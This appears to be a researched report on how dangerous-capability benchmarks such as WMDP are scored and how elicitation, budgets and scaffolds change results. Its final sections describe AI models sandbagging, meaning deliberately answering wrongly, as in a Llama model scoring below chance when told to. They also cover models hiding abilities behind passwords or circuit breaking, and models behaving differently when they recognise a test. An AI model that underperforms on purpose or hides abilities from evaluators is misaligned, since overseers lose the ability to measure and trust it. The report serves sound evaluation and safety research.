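Reflection used a jury of three models to mark answers to the 96 open questions in World-Class Biology, with the majority deciding. Beam scored 37.9%, compared with a reference score of 14%, which is above the average for biologists with doctorates. All three jurors were also among the 13 models being compared, so each helped to mark its own answers. Beam wasn't a juror, and majority voting limits the effect of one biased juror. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen had found no sign that their graders favoured their own answers, but they used different models and questions.

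### Leaked and saturated tests

Anyone can download WMDP's questions, so later models may have been trained on them. As a precedent, *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's acknowledgement that GPT-4's training included data from two mathematics benchmarks.

If a model scores *s* overall and has memorised a fraction *c* of the answers, its score on the remaining questions is (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). A model that scores 78.1% would score 75.7% on the rest if it had memorised 10% of the answers, and 68.7% if it had memorised 30%. A small leak therefore distorts the score less than the longest-answer rule could, but outsiders usually don't know *c*.

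Memorising the answers is different from having learned from the scientific papers behind the questions. A model that learned virology from published papers has real knowledge of the subject. A model that memorised a leaked answer can still repeat that fact to a user, but its score is no longer good evidence of how it would do on questions that didn't leak.

*MEQA* (Raldua Veuthey, Majid and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to guard against memorisation, such as writing questions from sources newer than the training data or keeping them private. It rates nine sets of cybersecurity questions against 44 detailed criteria that cover memorisation and other issues. WMDP's cybersecurity part averaged 3.5 out of 5, the second-highest rating. Most of the sets did well on reproducibility and comparability but badly on checking whether rewording a prompt changes the answer and on reporting statistical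 uncertainty.

Because the VCT's questions are private, they are less likely to leak, but outside researchers can't easily check them for the kinds of errors or shortcuts that O'Brien and colleagues found in WMDP.

A benchmark is saturated when models score too close to the maximum for their scores to distinguish them. Scores can also bunch together well below the maximum. On SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Beam scored 61% and the next four models scored between 60% and 60.7%. The test has only 100 questions, so the standard error is about five points and Beam's lead could easily be due to chance. The scores alone can't show whether the remaining questions are too hard for current models or have faulty answer keys.

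All 13 models also beat the expert reference of 31% on that test, so beating it no longer distinguishes one model from another. Evaluators can write harder questions, but then they can't compare new scores with old ones.

### Skills that a written question can't test

The VCT measures how well someone answers difficult written questions about laboratory problems, which is only part of a virologist's job. Beam scored more than twice as high as virologists, but it isn't twice as good at virology, since virologists can also run the experiments.

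Much of the rest is tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. Chan and colleagues conclude that tacit knowledge and physical execution remain substantial barriers, and that a VCT score doesn't establish the ability to carry out an experiment from start to finish. They also cite an argument that people overstate how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. Laboratory trials can address that dispute in a way that more written questions probably can't.

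Some written questions get close to testing tacit knowledge by asking about faults that people normally learn to recognise through lab work. But these questions already contain an expert's description of the fault. A novice might not notice the important detail, think to mention it, or be able to carry out the advice. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe a related failure in their own work, where questions often resembled exam questions rather than anything the relevant user would ask.

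The expert scores may also understate what experts can do. When UK AISI paid people a bonus for each correct answer, some typed a short wrong answer to hard questions and moved on. A model may appear to beat experts partly because the experts weren't trying very hard. There is no evidence that this happened with the VCT, but to interpret the virologists' 22% score, a reader would need to know how the testers recruited and paid them.

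The same gap between written and practical tests may exist in cybersecurity. Among the four models in Meta's comparison, Llama 4 Maverick had the highest score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions (70.5%) and gpt-oss-120b the lowest (61.4%). But gpt-oss-120b solved 11 of 40 practical hacking challenges, while Llama 4 Maverick solved seven, the fewest of the four. A difference of four challenges could be chance, and four models are too few to establish a pattern.

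### How two developers used WMDP

Meta compared Code World Model with three open-weight models already available. It scored lowest of the four on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions and was broadly at or below the others' level elsewhere. Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the existing risk, and rated it "moderate". Meta acknowledged that its tests don't cover every ability that could help an attacker, and that results varied somewhat with the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) and access to tools.

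This claim is weaker than saying the model couldn't help a novice, and it is easier to support. If picking the longest answer raises all four scores by similar amounts, the comparison may still hold, but it wouldn't if Meta had brought the other three models much closer to their best performance than it brought its own.

Reflection also judged Beam against other open-weight models, whose scores on the chemistry questions ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. It rated Beam's effect on chemical weapons risk as "Limited", citing its own tests and an outside evaluation. The company says a higher WMDP score would not by itself show an operational ability to make chemical weapons. A lower score obtained without reasoning is also weak evidence that a model lacks this ability, yet Reflection describes Beam's 62.4% as showing "limited WMDP-related capabilities".

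Reflection also concludes that Beam's chemical knowledge remains at the level of general, publicly available science. WMDP's questions exclude sensitive material, so no score on it can support that conclusion, which has to rest on the other evidence.

### What general benchmarks leave out

Unlike WMDP and the VCT, most widely used benchmarks don't target dangerous subjects. Prandi and colleagues tried to measure how much these benchmarks leave out by comparing them with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act and lists model capabilities and behavioural tendencies that matter for large-scale risks. They had a language model sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into 13 capabilities and nine tendencies. The benchmarks included MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set that experts wrote for advanced models.

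| Capability in the Code | Questions found |
|---|---|
| Processing several kinds of media | 9,502 |
| Long-term planning | 851 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

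The large number at the top is misleading because most of the questions it counts describe something visual in words, such as a geometrical figure, and don't require the model to process an image. Most of the corpus is classified as testing tendencies, especially the tendency to state falsehoods, because the classifier often labeled ordinary factual questions that way.

Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks can't provide enough evidence of compliance on their own. That seems right, but the zeros in the table apply only to these six benchmarks. The researchers left out WMDP, the VCT and coding benchmarks, and acknowledge that companies also use specialised, often confidential tests. The table therefore doesn't show that nobody tests for self-replication.

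The small counts are also less certain than they look. The researchers checked the classifier against 597 questions labelled by experts and found substantial agreement overall. But if only 17 questions in the whole corpus concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities, such a sample would contain 0.05 of them on average, so the check provides almost no evidence of how well the classifier recognises them. The count also depends on how these questions are defined. The classifier found 16 in MMLU, whereas O'Brien and colleagues excluded MMLU's virology questions from their test of harmless biology because they thought the questions overlapped too much with WMDP. Even if the true number were 20 times higher, it would still be a tiny share of the corpus.

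### Why evaluators still use fixed questions

A fixed benchmark takes a lot of work to write but little to run, and Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe question sets as UK AISI's broadest and fastest tests. Other researchers can repeat the test on the same questions, and a large set gives a precise score. With 1,273 questions, the standard error around Code World Model's 78.1% is 1.2 points. Reflection's agent tests in biology used ten DNA sequences each, and with ten independent tasks, the standard error around an 80% success rate would be nearly 13 points. The agent tests are closer to the real concern, but with so few tasks they can miss changes that a large set of fixed questions would easily detect.

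Fixed questions are especially useful for testing whether a change to a model has worked. In the original WMDP experiments, unlearning reduced Zephyr-7B's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57%. The questions, prompt and scoring were the same before and after, so blind guessing and leaked questions can't easily explain such a large drop. The same consistency let O'Brien and colleagues compare models trained with and without dangerous material. However, their experiment with false papers showed that training can also change how well a model exploits the shortcuts, which can distort the comparison.

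## How elicitation changes a score

A fixed set of tasks also makes it easy to measure the effect of elicitation. An evaluator keeps the model and the tasks the same, changes the prompt, the tools or the inference budget, and compares the scores. In published comparisons, the difference has ranged from almost nothing to more than 50 percentage points. Most of the largest differences occurred when the original setup lacked something the task required, such as instructions, memory or time.

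### Clearer prompts

The easiest technique is to reword the request. An evaluator can remove an ambiguity, specify the form of the answer, add a few solved examples or tell the model to work in stages. Clearer instructions prevent failures that have little to do with the model's knowledge of chemistry, but they don't add to that knowledge. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, lists many such failures in its guidelines for elicitation. A model may respond that it can't use the internet when it can, do half the task and suggest that someone else finish it, or wait for confirmation when nobody is there to give it. Anyone who can type a message can try a better prompt, though a novice may not realise that the prompt was the problem.

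*ClawsBench* (2026) reports an extreme example, though it tests AI agents on office work in simulated workspaces, not on dangerous capabilities. On one scaffold, the models completed 0% to 8% of the tasks without extra instructions, and 39% to 63% with written guidance on the relevant skills and a general prompt. Without these additions, many runs ended within three steps, apparently because the models lacked information about their tools rather than the ability to use them. With them, the five best models scored within 10 percentage points of one another, so the instructions affected scores far more than the choice among those five models did.

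### Longer reasoning and larger budgets

Many current models have a setting for how much reasoning they do before they answer. When a model works over many steps, evaluators also cap the number of steps, the time, or the total number of tokens it may read and write. Raising these limits lets the model try more approaches, check its work and recover from mistakes. A user needs money to raise them, but very little skill.

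UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes how UK AISI and the security company Irregular measured the effect of a larger budget per attempt on hacking tasks. Each ran some of its private tasks on models released in or before November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps. Long runs exceed the amount of text a model can read at once, so AISI used compaction, in which software condenses the earlier part of a run. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Recent models could benefit from 10 to 50 times the usual budget, while older ones gained less.

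Success rates rose by roughly the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. The institute illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling would add about 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

At AISI's limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which many attackers could afford. Evaluators pay more because they run many tasks several times each. But at the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550, a small sum for a decision as important as a release. In another test, on two practice networks, UK AISI found gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and noted that the operator needed no particular technical sophistication to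 do this.

A low token cap understates capability most on long tasks. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measures this with the 80% time horizon, the length of task, in a skilled human's working time, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best recent models on AISI's narrow hacking tasks, the estimated horizon was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. One of the practice networks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A low cap also makes progress look slower. The trend across models from the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget because newer models gained more from the additional tokens.

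These gains don't appear on every kind of task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models the same scaffold and much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They compared the results with what the models had achieved by the usual stopping point:

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
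|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large. Their scores rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, according to UK AISI. HealthBench scores barely changed even though the budget rose more than 600-fold. The institute's explanation is that more computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. If that is right, a larger budget might improve advice about laboratory work less than it improves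 hacking, but none of these benchmarks tests that. The gains are averages, with large differences between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems.

### Repeated attempts

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 10% chance per attempt, ten attempts give

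1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

It would take 29 attempts to reach 95%. The model has not changed, and any user can ask the same question again. Evaluators often report this kind of result as pass@k, the share of items on which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

The 65% figure is usually too high for a benchmark on which a model averages 10%. It would be right if the model had a 10% chance of solving each item. If it had a 50% chance on a fifth of the items and no chance on the rest, it would still average 10%, but ten attempts would solve only about 20% of the items. If it always solved a tenth of them and never solved the others, ten attempts would solve 10%. A failure on an item is some evidence that the next attempt will fail too, because both attempts share whatever makes the item hard. A model that lacks a necessary fact lacks it every time, and it may misread an ambiguous instruction the same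 way on each attempt.

Attempts within a single run depend on one another more directly, because the model can read its earlier answers and may learn from them or keep repeating the same one. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when the model submitted three equivalent answers in a row. An evaluator who wants to know what ten attempts would achieve should run ten attempts, since the formula can't supply the missing information about the items.

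When a model makes several attempts, a correct one is also useful only to someone who can recognise it. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeatedly and told them either whether each submission was correct or only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, submissions after the first added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. Feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

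Even the 9.3 points reflect lenient scoring, because the researchers gave credit if any submission in the run was correct, whether or not the model could identify it. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

A hacker knows an attempt has worked when they gain access to the system, but a novice with ten conflicting answers about a laboratory procedure may be unable to tell which is right. If one answer in ten is correct and the novice picks at random, the chance of success is 10%, the same as with a single attempt. Suppose the novice has a rough check that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, ten of them right, it would accept nine right ones and nine wrong ones, so half of the accepted answers would still be wrong. An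 expert with a better check gets more from the same ten attempts. Trying each answer in practice would show which is right, but a failed break-in can alert the defenders, and a failed experiment uses up materials.

Evaluators also have to decide how to divide a fixed token budget. They could use 50 million tokens on one long attempt or on ten attempts of 5 million each. McFadyen and colleagues found that shorter parallel attempts worked best on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where the model only answers questions. They worked least well where the model had to build up progress in a computer environment, presumably because each new attempt has to repeat that work.

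### Tools and scaffolds

A tool lets a model do something it does badly or can't do with text alone. With a Python interpreter it can calculate reliably, and with a search engine it can look up facts it never learned. Many chat products include both. Connecting a model to specialised software takes some programming, so a skilled user can get more from tools than a novice can. The score then measures the model and its tools together, which is appropriate if the relevant user would have the same tools.

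A scaffold also determines what a model remembers from one step to the next. Writing a good one takes experience, but anyone can install a published one. The choice of scaffold can greatly affect a score, as it did in a September 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The games have no instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test dangerous capabilities, and a perfect score would not show that Astra could help anyone cause harm.

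In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives results for two scaffolds, or "harnesses", at six levels of reasoning effort. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

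| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores on the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap between the two setups was 35.9 points at maximum and 45.1 at high. Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points on the Standard harness but less than one point on the Provider Adapter. With no reasoning, Astra scored far higher on the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort on the Standard harness. An evaluator who had only the Standard harness might reasonably have concluded that the model found these games difficult. A limited budget doesn't explain the low score, because the 62.7% run cost about $26,000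 and the 99.9% run about $19,000.

Other changes of scaffold make little difference. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's default scaffolds with two popular coding products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The products didn't greatly change the length of task that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 could complete. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively, whereas its test tasks run without human help. METR's default scaffolds probably already gave the models most of what they needed, while ARC Prize's Standard harness discarded reasoning that Astra could otherwise have reused. A specialised scaffold might still matter for some dangerous tasks, and evaluators can't tell without trying one.

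### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model itself and can teach it to use a tool properly, follow a required format or stop refusing. It takes more skill than changing a prompt, and it requires either the model's weights or a fine-tuning service from the developer. The developer can always do it, and so can anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model or stolen a closed one. A novice can't easily fine-tune a model, but may be able to download a version that someone else has fine-tuned.

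In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) tested whether less resource-intensive techniques could replace fine-tuning. They trained language models to hide abilities, simulating deliberate underperformance, and then tried to recover those abilities. Prompting was enough on multiple-choice questions, but on a task that required writing code, only fine-tuning recovered the abilities of the most resistant models. So if prompting works on WMDP, a tester still has little reason to assume that it will be enough for a hacking task.

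It can be hard to tell whether fine-tuning has brought out an ability or created one. A few dozen examples of the answer format clearly don't teach virology, but several thousand solved virology problems might. For a danger rating, this distinction matters less than who could do the training. If the relevant attacker could do it, the resulting ability is obtainable from the model, whatever its origin. If only the developer could, the result belongs in a rule-out argument, where the developer deliberately tries to elicit more than attackers could.

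### The "five to twenty times" figure

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* states that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute. The evident origin of this figure is a review from December 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The researchers wanted to compare techniques that people had tested on different benchmarks, so they converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain:

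1. take a model trained with compute *C* and measure its performance with the technique;
2. estimate the compute *C*′ that a model would need to perform equally well without the technique;
3. divide *C*′ by *C*.

Toolformer, a small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outperformed GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so tool use improved Toolformer's scores by as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the compute used in Toolformer's original training.

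Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques had a gain above 5 and some had a gain above 20. Many of these figures are lower bounds, because the researchers knew only that the improved model had beaten some larger one. Summarizing the results as "between five and twenty" is misleading, because both numbers are minimums and some individual results fall outside that range. Training on human instructions and preferences gave a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions, but no gain on many other language benchmarks.

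The review is also a poor guide to how much an evaluator could improve a model today. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. They took results from the papers that introduced the techniques, and those papers are likely to report the successful cases. The models were roughly of the GPT-3 generation, whereas developers now build step-by-step reasoning, instruction following and tool use into their products before release. An evaluator who starts with a 2026 chat model therefore already has much of the benefit. Evaluators also can't simply multiply gains in one area by gains in another.

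METR (2024) also estimated the effect of elicitation, using agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. METR warns that the difficulty of its tasks may have matched the best GPT-4 agents too closely, which would exaggerate the effect. A better prompt can raise the score a lot on tasks that the model only just fails, but it can't change the score much on tasks that the model has no chance of solving or already solves every time. Therefore, no general multiplier can correct an under-elicited score, and evaluators have to measure the effect on the tasks that concern them.

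### Running an elicitation experiment

Trying things until the score goes up is a bad experiment, because it doesn't separate real improvements from luck or show anyone else what happened. Three sources describe a better procedure. UK AISI has its structured protocol, METR has its 2024 guidelines, and a group of government bodies issued the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* in July 2026 as guidance for outside evaluators. Put together, and applied to a benchmark of 100 open questions, their advice looks roughly like this:

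1. **Divide the questions.** The evaluator might set aside four for exploration, 71 for tuning and 25 for the final evaluation. The Network suggests 2 to 5 exploratory items, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for evaluation, with no overlap.
2. **Choose a baseline.** This is the setup that later changes have to beat, such as the model with its default settings and a plain prompt. The evaluator also decides in advance how to analyse the results.
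3. **Run a pilot.** A few questions are enough to check that the code works and saves the full transcripts. A score far below the developer's own may mean that a provider is serving a damaged or compressed version of the model.
4. **Explore by hand.** With the four exploratory questions, the evaluator reads every answer closely and tries different prompts to learn how the model behaves.
5. **Tune.** The evaluator tries prompts, reasoning settings, tools and perhaps fine-tuning on the 71 tuning questions, reads the failures after each round, and fixes the most important causes.
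6. **Freeze the setup and evaluate.** The evaluator runs the chosen setup on the 25 untouched questions, several times each. Running the baseline on the same questions at this point gives a fair estimate of the improvement.

The evaluator records every setting tried during elicitation, including those that didn't help. The record should cover the model version, provider, prompts, code version, sampling parameters, reasoning effort, number of attempts and whether the model's safeguards were on. UK AISI asks its researchers to report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments.

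Evaluators find out why a model failed by reading transcripts, which is slow. METR sorts the causes into spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs. Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, a refusal, and an answer that the model submits without checking although it has plenty of tokens left. Real failures have no obvious fix, such as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes on other tasks.

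Under METR's guidelines, evaluators can stop tuning once they have fixed or patched all the spurious failures and addressed every major type of failure. They can also stop once they have dealt with the five main causes and new ones keep appearing. METR's underlying test is whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance. Evaluators can check this by asking another team to try. They may also add a safety margin for improvements that nobody has found yet.

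METR and the Network differ on what evaluators may do after the final run. The Network reserves the evaluation set for the reported result, after tuning. METR wants evaluators to fix spurious failures even in the final run, by rerunning the task, continuing from the point of failure or counting the run as a success. Suppose the model answers 10 of the 25 evaluation questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and refuses five. The raw score is 40%, or 60% if the evaluator counts the refusals as successes. If a helpful-only model answers the five refused questions with the same accuracy as the original model had on the other 20, the expected score is 50%.

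METR's approach avoids rating a model as harmless because of a bug. But evaluators using it usually check only failed runs for problems, which biases the score upwards, and METR acknowledges that it can overestimate a model if they wrongly classify failures as spurious. This bias does little harm to a rule-out claim, because a low score despite the bias is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability, but it is a serious problem for a rule-in claim. Rerunning the affected questions and publishing the scores from before and after the repair would largely address both kinds of error.

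METR calls its guidelines "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not run a full evaluation with them before publication. It suggests trying the whole procedure on a model whose abilities are already well known. If the model fails easy tasks that it usually does well on, the procedure probably needs fixing.

### How tuning on the reported items inflates a score

Suppose an evaluator doesn't divide the questions into sets, but tries 20 equally good prompts on all 100 questions and reports the best score. With any of the prompts, the model always answers 20 questions correctly, always fails 40, and has a 50% chance of answering each of the other 40 correctly. On average, it answers 20 + (0.5 × 40) = 40 questions correctly, so its true average score is 40%.

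Each prompt's score will still vary, because the 40 uncertain questions behave like coin tosses. The standard deviation is √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.2 questions. The best score from 20 prompts will average about 46%. The evaluator then reports that prompt engineering has added six points, although it has added nothing. If the evaluator runs the winning prompt again, its score will average 40%. A developer that wanted a low score could instead pick the lowest-scoring prompt, which would average about 34%.

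Reading the failures and writing fixes for them can inflate the score much more. Suppose the evaluator finds a generally useful instruction, such as telling the model to check its units, that raises the true success rate from 40% to 50%. The evaluator then adds a hint for each of 12 failed questions, for example that a certain reagent decomposes in water. The score on the 100 test questions rises to 62%, but on 100 new questions of the same kind, where those hints are irrelevant, it would be about 50%. Only 10 of the 22 points gained come from better elicitation, and the rest come from knowledge of the test.

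An evaluation set that wasn't used for tuning would reveal this, because the hints wouldn't help there. The setup might even do worse than expected on new questions if a long list of irrelevant hints distracts the model. METR therefore treats a much higher score on the tuning tasks than on the evaluation set as a warning sign, and recommends also testing a less heavily tuned version.

With only 25 evaluation questions, however, a score of 50% has a standard error of 10 points and a 95% interval from about 30% to 70%, which is too wide to distinguish it from the inflated 62%. Repeating each question several times averages out the luck of individual attempts, but 25 questions are still a small sample of the subject. The Network says its percentages are a rule of thumb and the absolute size of the sets is what usually matters. With a benchmark of 1,273 questions, an evaluator could tune on 200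 and keep more than 1,000 untouched. With only 100 questions, it may be better to tune on a similar benchmark and keep all 100 for the final test, provided the two benchmarks are alike enough for the improvements to transfer.

### One setup for every model, or the best for each

If every model gets the same prompt, tools and budget, a difference in scores can't come from a difference in treatment. McFadyen and colleagues used one scaffold for all their models for this reason, and presented the results as a lower bound on what the models could do. But an identical setup can suit one model much better than another, and a model's score with a prompt that works badly for it reveals little about what it could do with a good one. The Network's approach is to keep the scoring the same in every case, and to choose how far to standardise the way models produce their answers based on the purpose of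 the evaluation.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. Its Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Comparisons that mix the two can mislead. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra was still far ahead, but the gap should have been reported as 55 points, not 92.

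For a danger rating, the best setup that the relevant users could obtain should take priority, because attackers have no reason to use the same setup for every model. For example, model A might score 35% and model B 45% with a shared setup, but 70% and 50% after two weeks of work on each. If a company's threshold is 60%, only A would cross it, although B scored higher with the shared setup.

When a rating depends on comparing models, as Meta's rating of Code World Model did, evaluators need to put equal effort into eliciting each model's capabilities. Using the same setup for every model may not achieve this if engineers designed the scaffold around one of them. Giving each model the same number of working days and the same tuning budget is fairer. But if evaluators already know how an older model tends to behave and still have to learn this about a new one, they are more likely to underestimate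 the new model.

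## When a model performs below its ability

An evaluator can improve the prompts, supply the right tools, raise the token limit and still get a score below the model's ability. The model may refuse to answer, deliberately give worse answers than it could (sandbagging), or recognise the test and behave differently from how it would with a real user. A better prompt may not prevent any of these behaviours.

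### Refusals

Refusals are usually easy to find, because the model writes that it won't help. An evaluator can count them and calculate the most they could have lowered the score. Since gpt-oss-120b declined only 1.7% of WMDP's chemistry questions, refusals lowered its score on them by at most 1.7 points. But if a model gets 30 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 50, its score without refusals could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. Its 60% success rate on the questions it answered is a poor estimate for the rest, because a model probably declines the questions that look most dangerous, and those may differ in difficulty.

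Partial refusals are harder to spot. A model may answer vaguely or leave out the key step, and a grader will give it the same mark as a model that can't supply that step.

The usual check is to run the same questions on a helpful-only version of the model. If the ordinary version scores 30% and the helpful-only version scores 70%, the ordinary version's reluctance probably explains most of the gap. If both score 30%, refusals are a less likely explanation, but the model may still be performing below its ability for another reason. Helpful-only training can correct only the kinds of underperformance that appear during training. A general aversion to harmful topics will probably appear as soon as the training includes some dangerous tasks, but underperformance confined to one evaluation may never appear.

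Training a model to stop refusing can also make its answers worse. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn that if the training targets only explicit refusals, the model may learn to give poor answers instead. When testers in their experiment trained models to stop refusing, scores on most tasks fell. A low score from a helpful-only model could therefore be a sign that the training damaged it. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the model's performance on harmless questions before and after the training.

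### Wrong answers on purpose

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on 1,000 WMDP questions. The model scored 58.6% under normal instructions and 15.6% when the prompt told it to underperform. It refused only 1–2% of the time, so counting refusals would have missed the underperformance.

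Blind guessing among four options gets 25% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points on 1,000 questions. The model's 15.6% is almost seven standard deviations below that, so it must have used its knowledge of the right answers to avoid them. The earlier formula for blind guessing implies that a model scoring 58.6% knows about 45% of the answers. If it deliberately missed all of those questions and guessed on the rest, it would score 55% × ¼, or about 14%, which is close to the observed 15.6%.

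A score far below chance is strong evidence of sandbagging, once the evaluator has ruled out a faulty answer key. A more careful sandbagger would aim for chance, which is 25% on a four-option test, or for the score of a weaker model. Evaluators can also look for odd patterns, such as a model that fails easy questions but answers hard ones correctly, or one that scores well below the trend of its predecessors. Underperforming on only a few tasks leaves a more noticeable gap, but underperforming on many gives the developer more chances to notice and correct the behaviour in training. Evaluators can't use these checks for unfamiliar abilities, because nobody knows what a normal result would be.

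A developer could cause sandbagging deliberately, by training a model to fail safety tests, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' high emissions, or by accident, for example with an unlearning procedure that suppresses dangerous knowledge without removing it. Models have also underperformed in controlled settings without being explicitly told to, according to an experiment cited by Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. That experiment shows that unprompted sandbagging is possible, but it doesn't measure how often sandbagging affects ordinary capability tests.

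### Abilities behind a password

To find out whether an elicitation technique can recover a hidden ability, researchers need a model that certainly has one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made such models by training a strong model on two kinds of example. When a problem came with a password, the correct response was a strong model's answer. When it came without one, the correct response was a much weaker model's answer. To an evaluator without the password, the resulting password-locked model looks weak. The researchers can use the password to measure its real ability, then test how much of that ability a technique recovers without it:

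recovery = (accuracy after elicitation − locked accuracy) / (accuracy with the password − locked accuracy).

A technique that changes nothing has a recovery of 0, and one that closes the whole gap has a recovery of 1.

Greenblatt and colleagues tried this on programming, mathematics, critiques of faulty code, and MMLU's multiple-choice questions. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, although the critiques never reached the level the password unlocked. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a worked solution.

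The quality of the demonstrations mattered. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own accuracy with the password, no matter how many demonstrations they got. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of an Anthropic evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

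The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which requires a way to recognise and reward correct answers but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the ability in programming and critiques but did worse in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has only about a 6% chance of producing a correct answer in a round of 640.

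*The Elicitation Game* added a kind of hidden ability that is harder to recover. Hofstätter and colleagues hid abilities with ordinary password locks and with a new method based on circuit breaking, which retrains a model so that its internal activations move away from their original values when the password is absent. They compared prompting, steering (altering the activations while the model runs) and fine-tuning. On multiple-choice questions, prompting worked on both kinds of model, but steering failed. Only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken models' programming ability. Combining techniques seemed to help. The researchers recommended fine-tuning whenever possible.

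Later results complicate that advice. Niyigaba and colleagues applied several techniques to Mistral models with both kinds of lock and got these accuracies:

| Model | Five worked examples in the prompt | Full fine-tuning (average of five runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base version | 57.8% | 28.2% |
| Password-locked, instruction-tuned version | 51.4% | 17.8% |
| Circuit-broken, base version | 26.8% | 58.4% |
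| Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned version | 28.1% | 29.4% |

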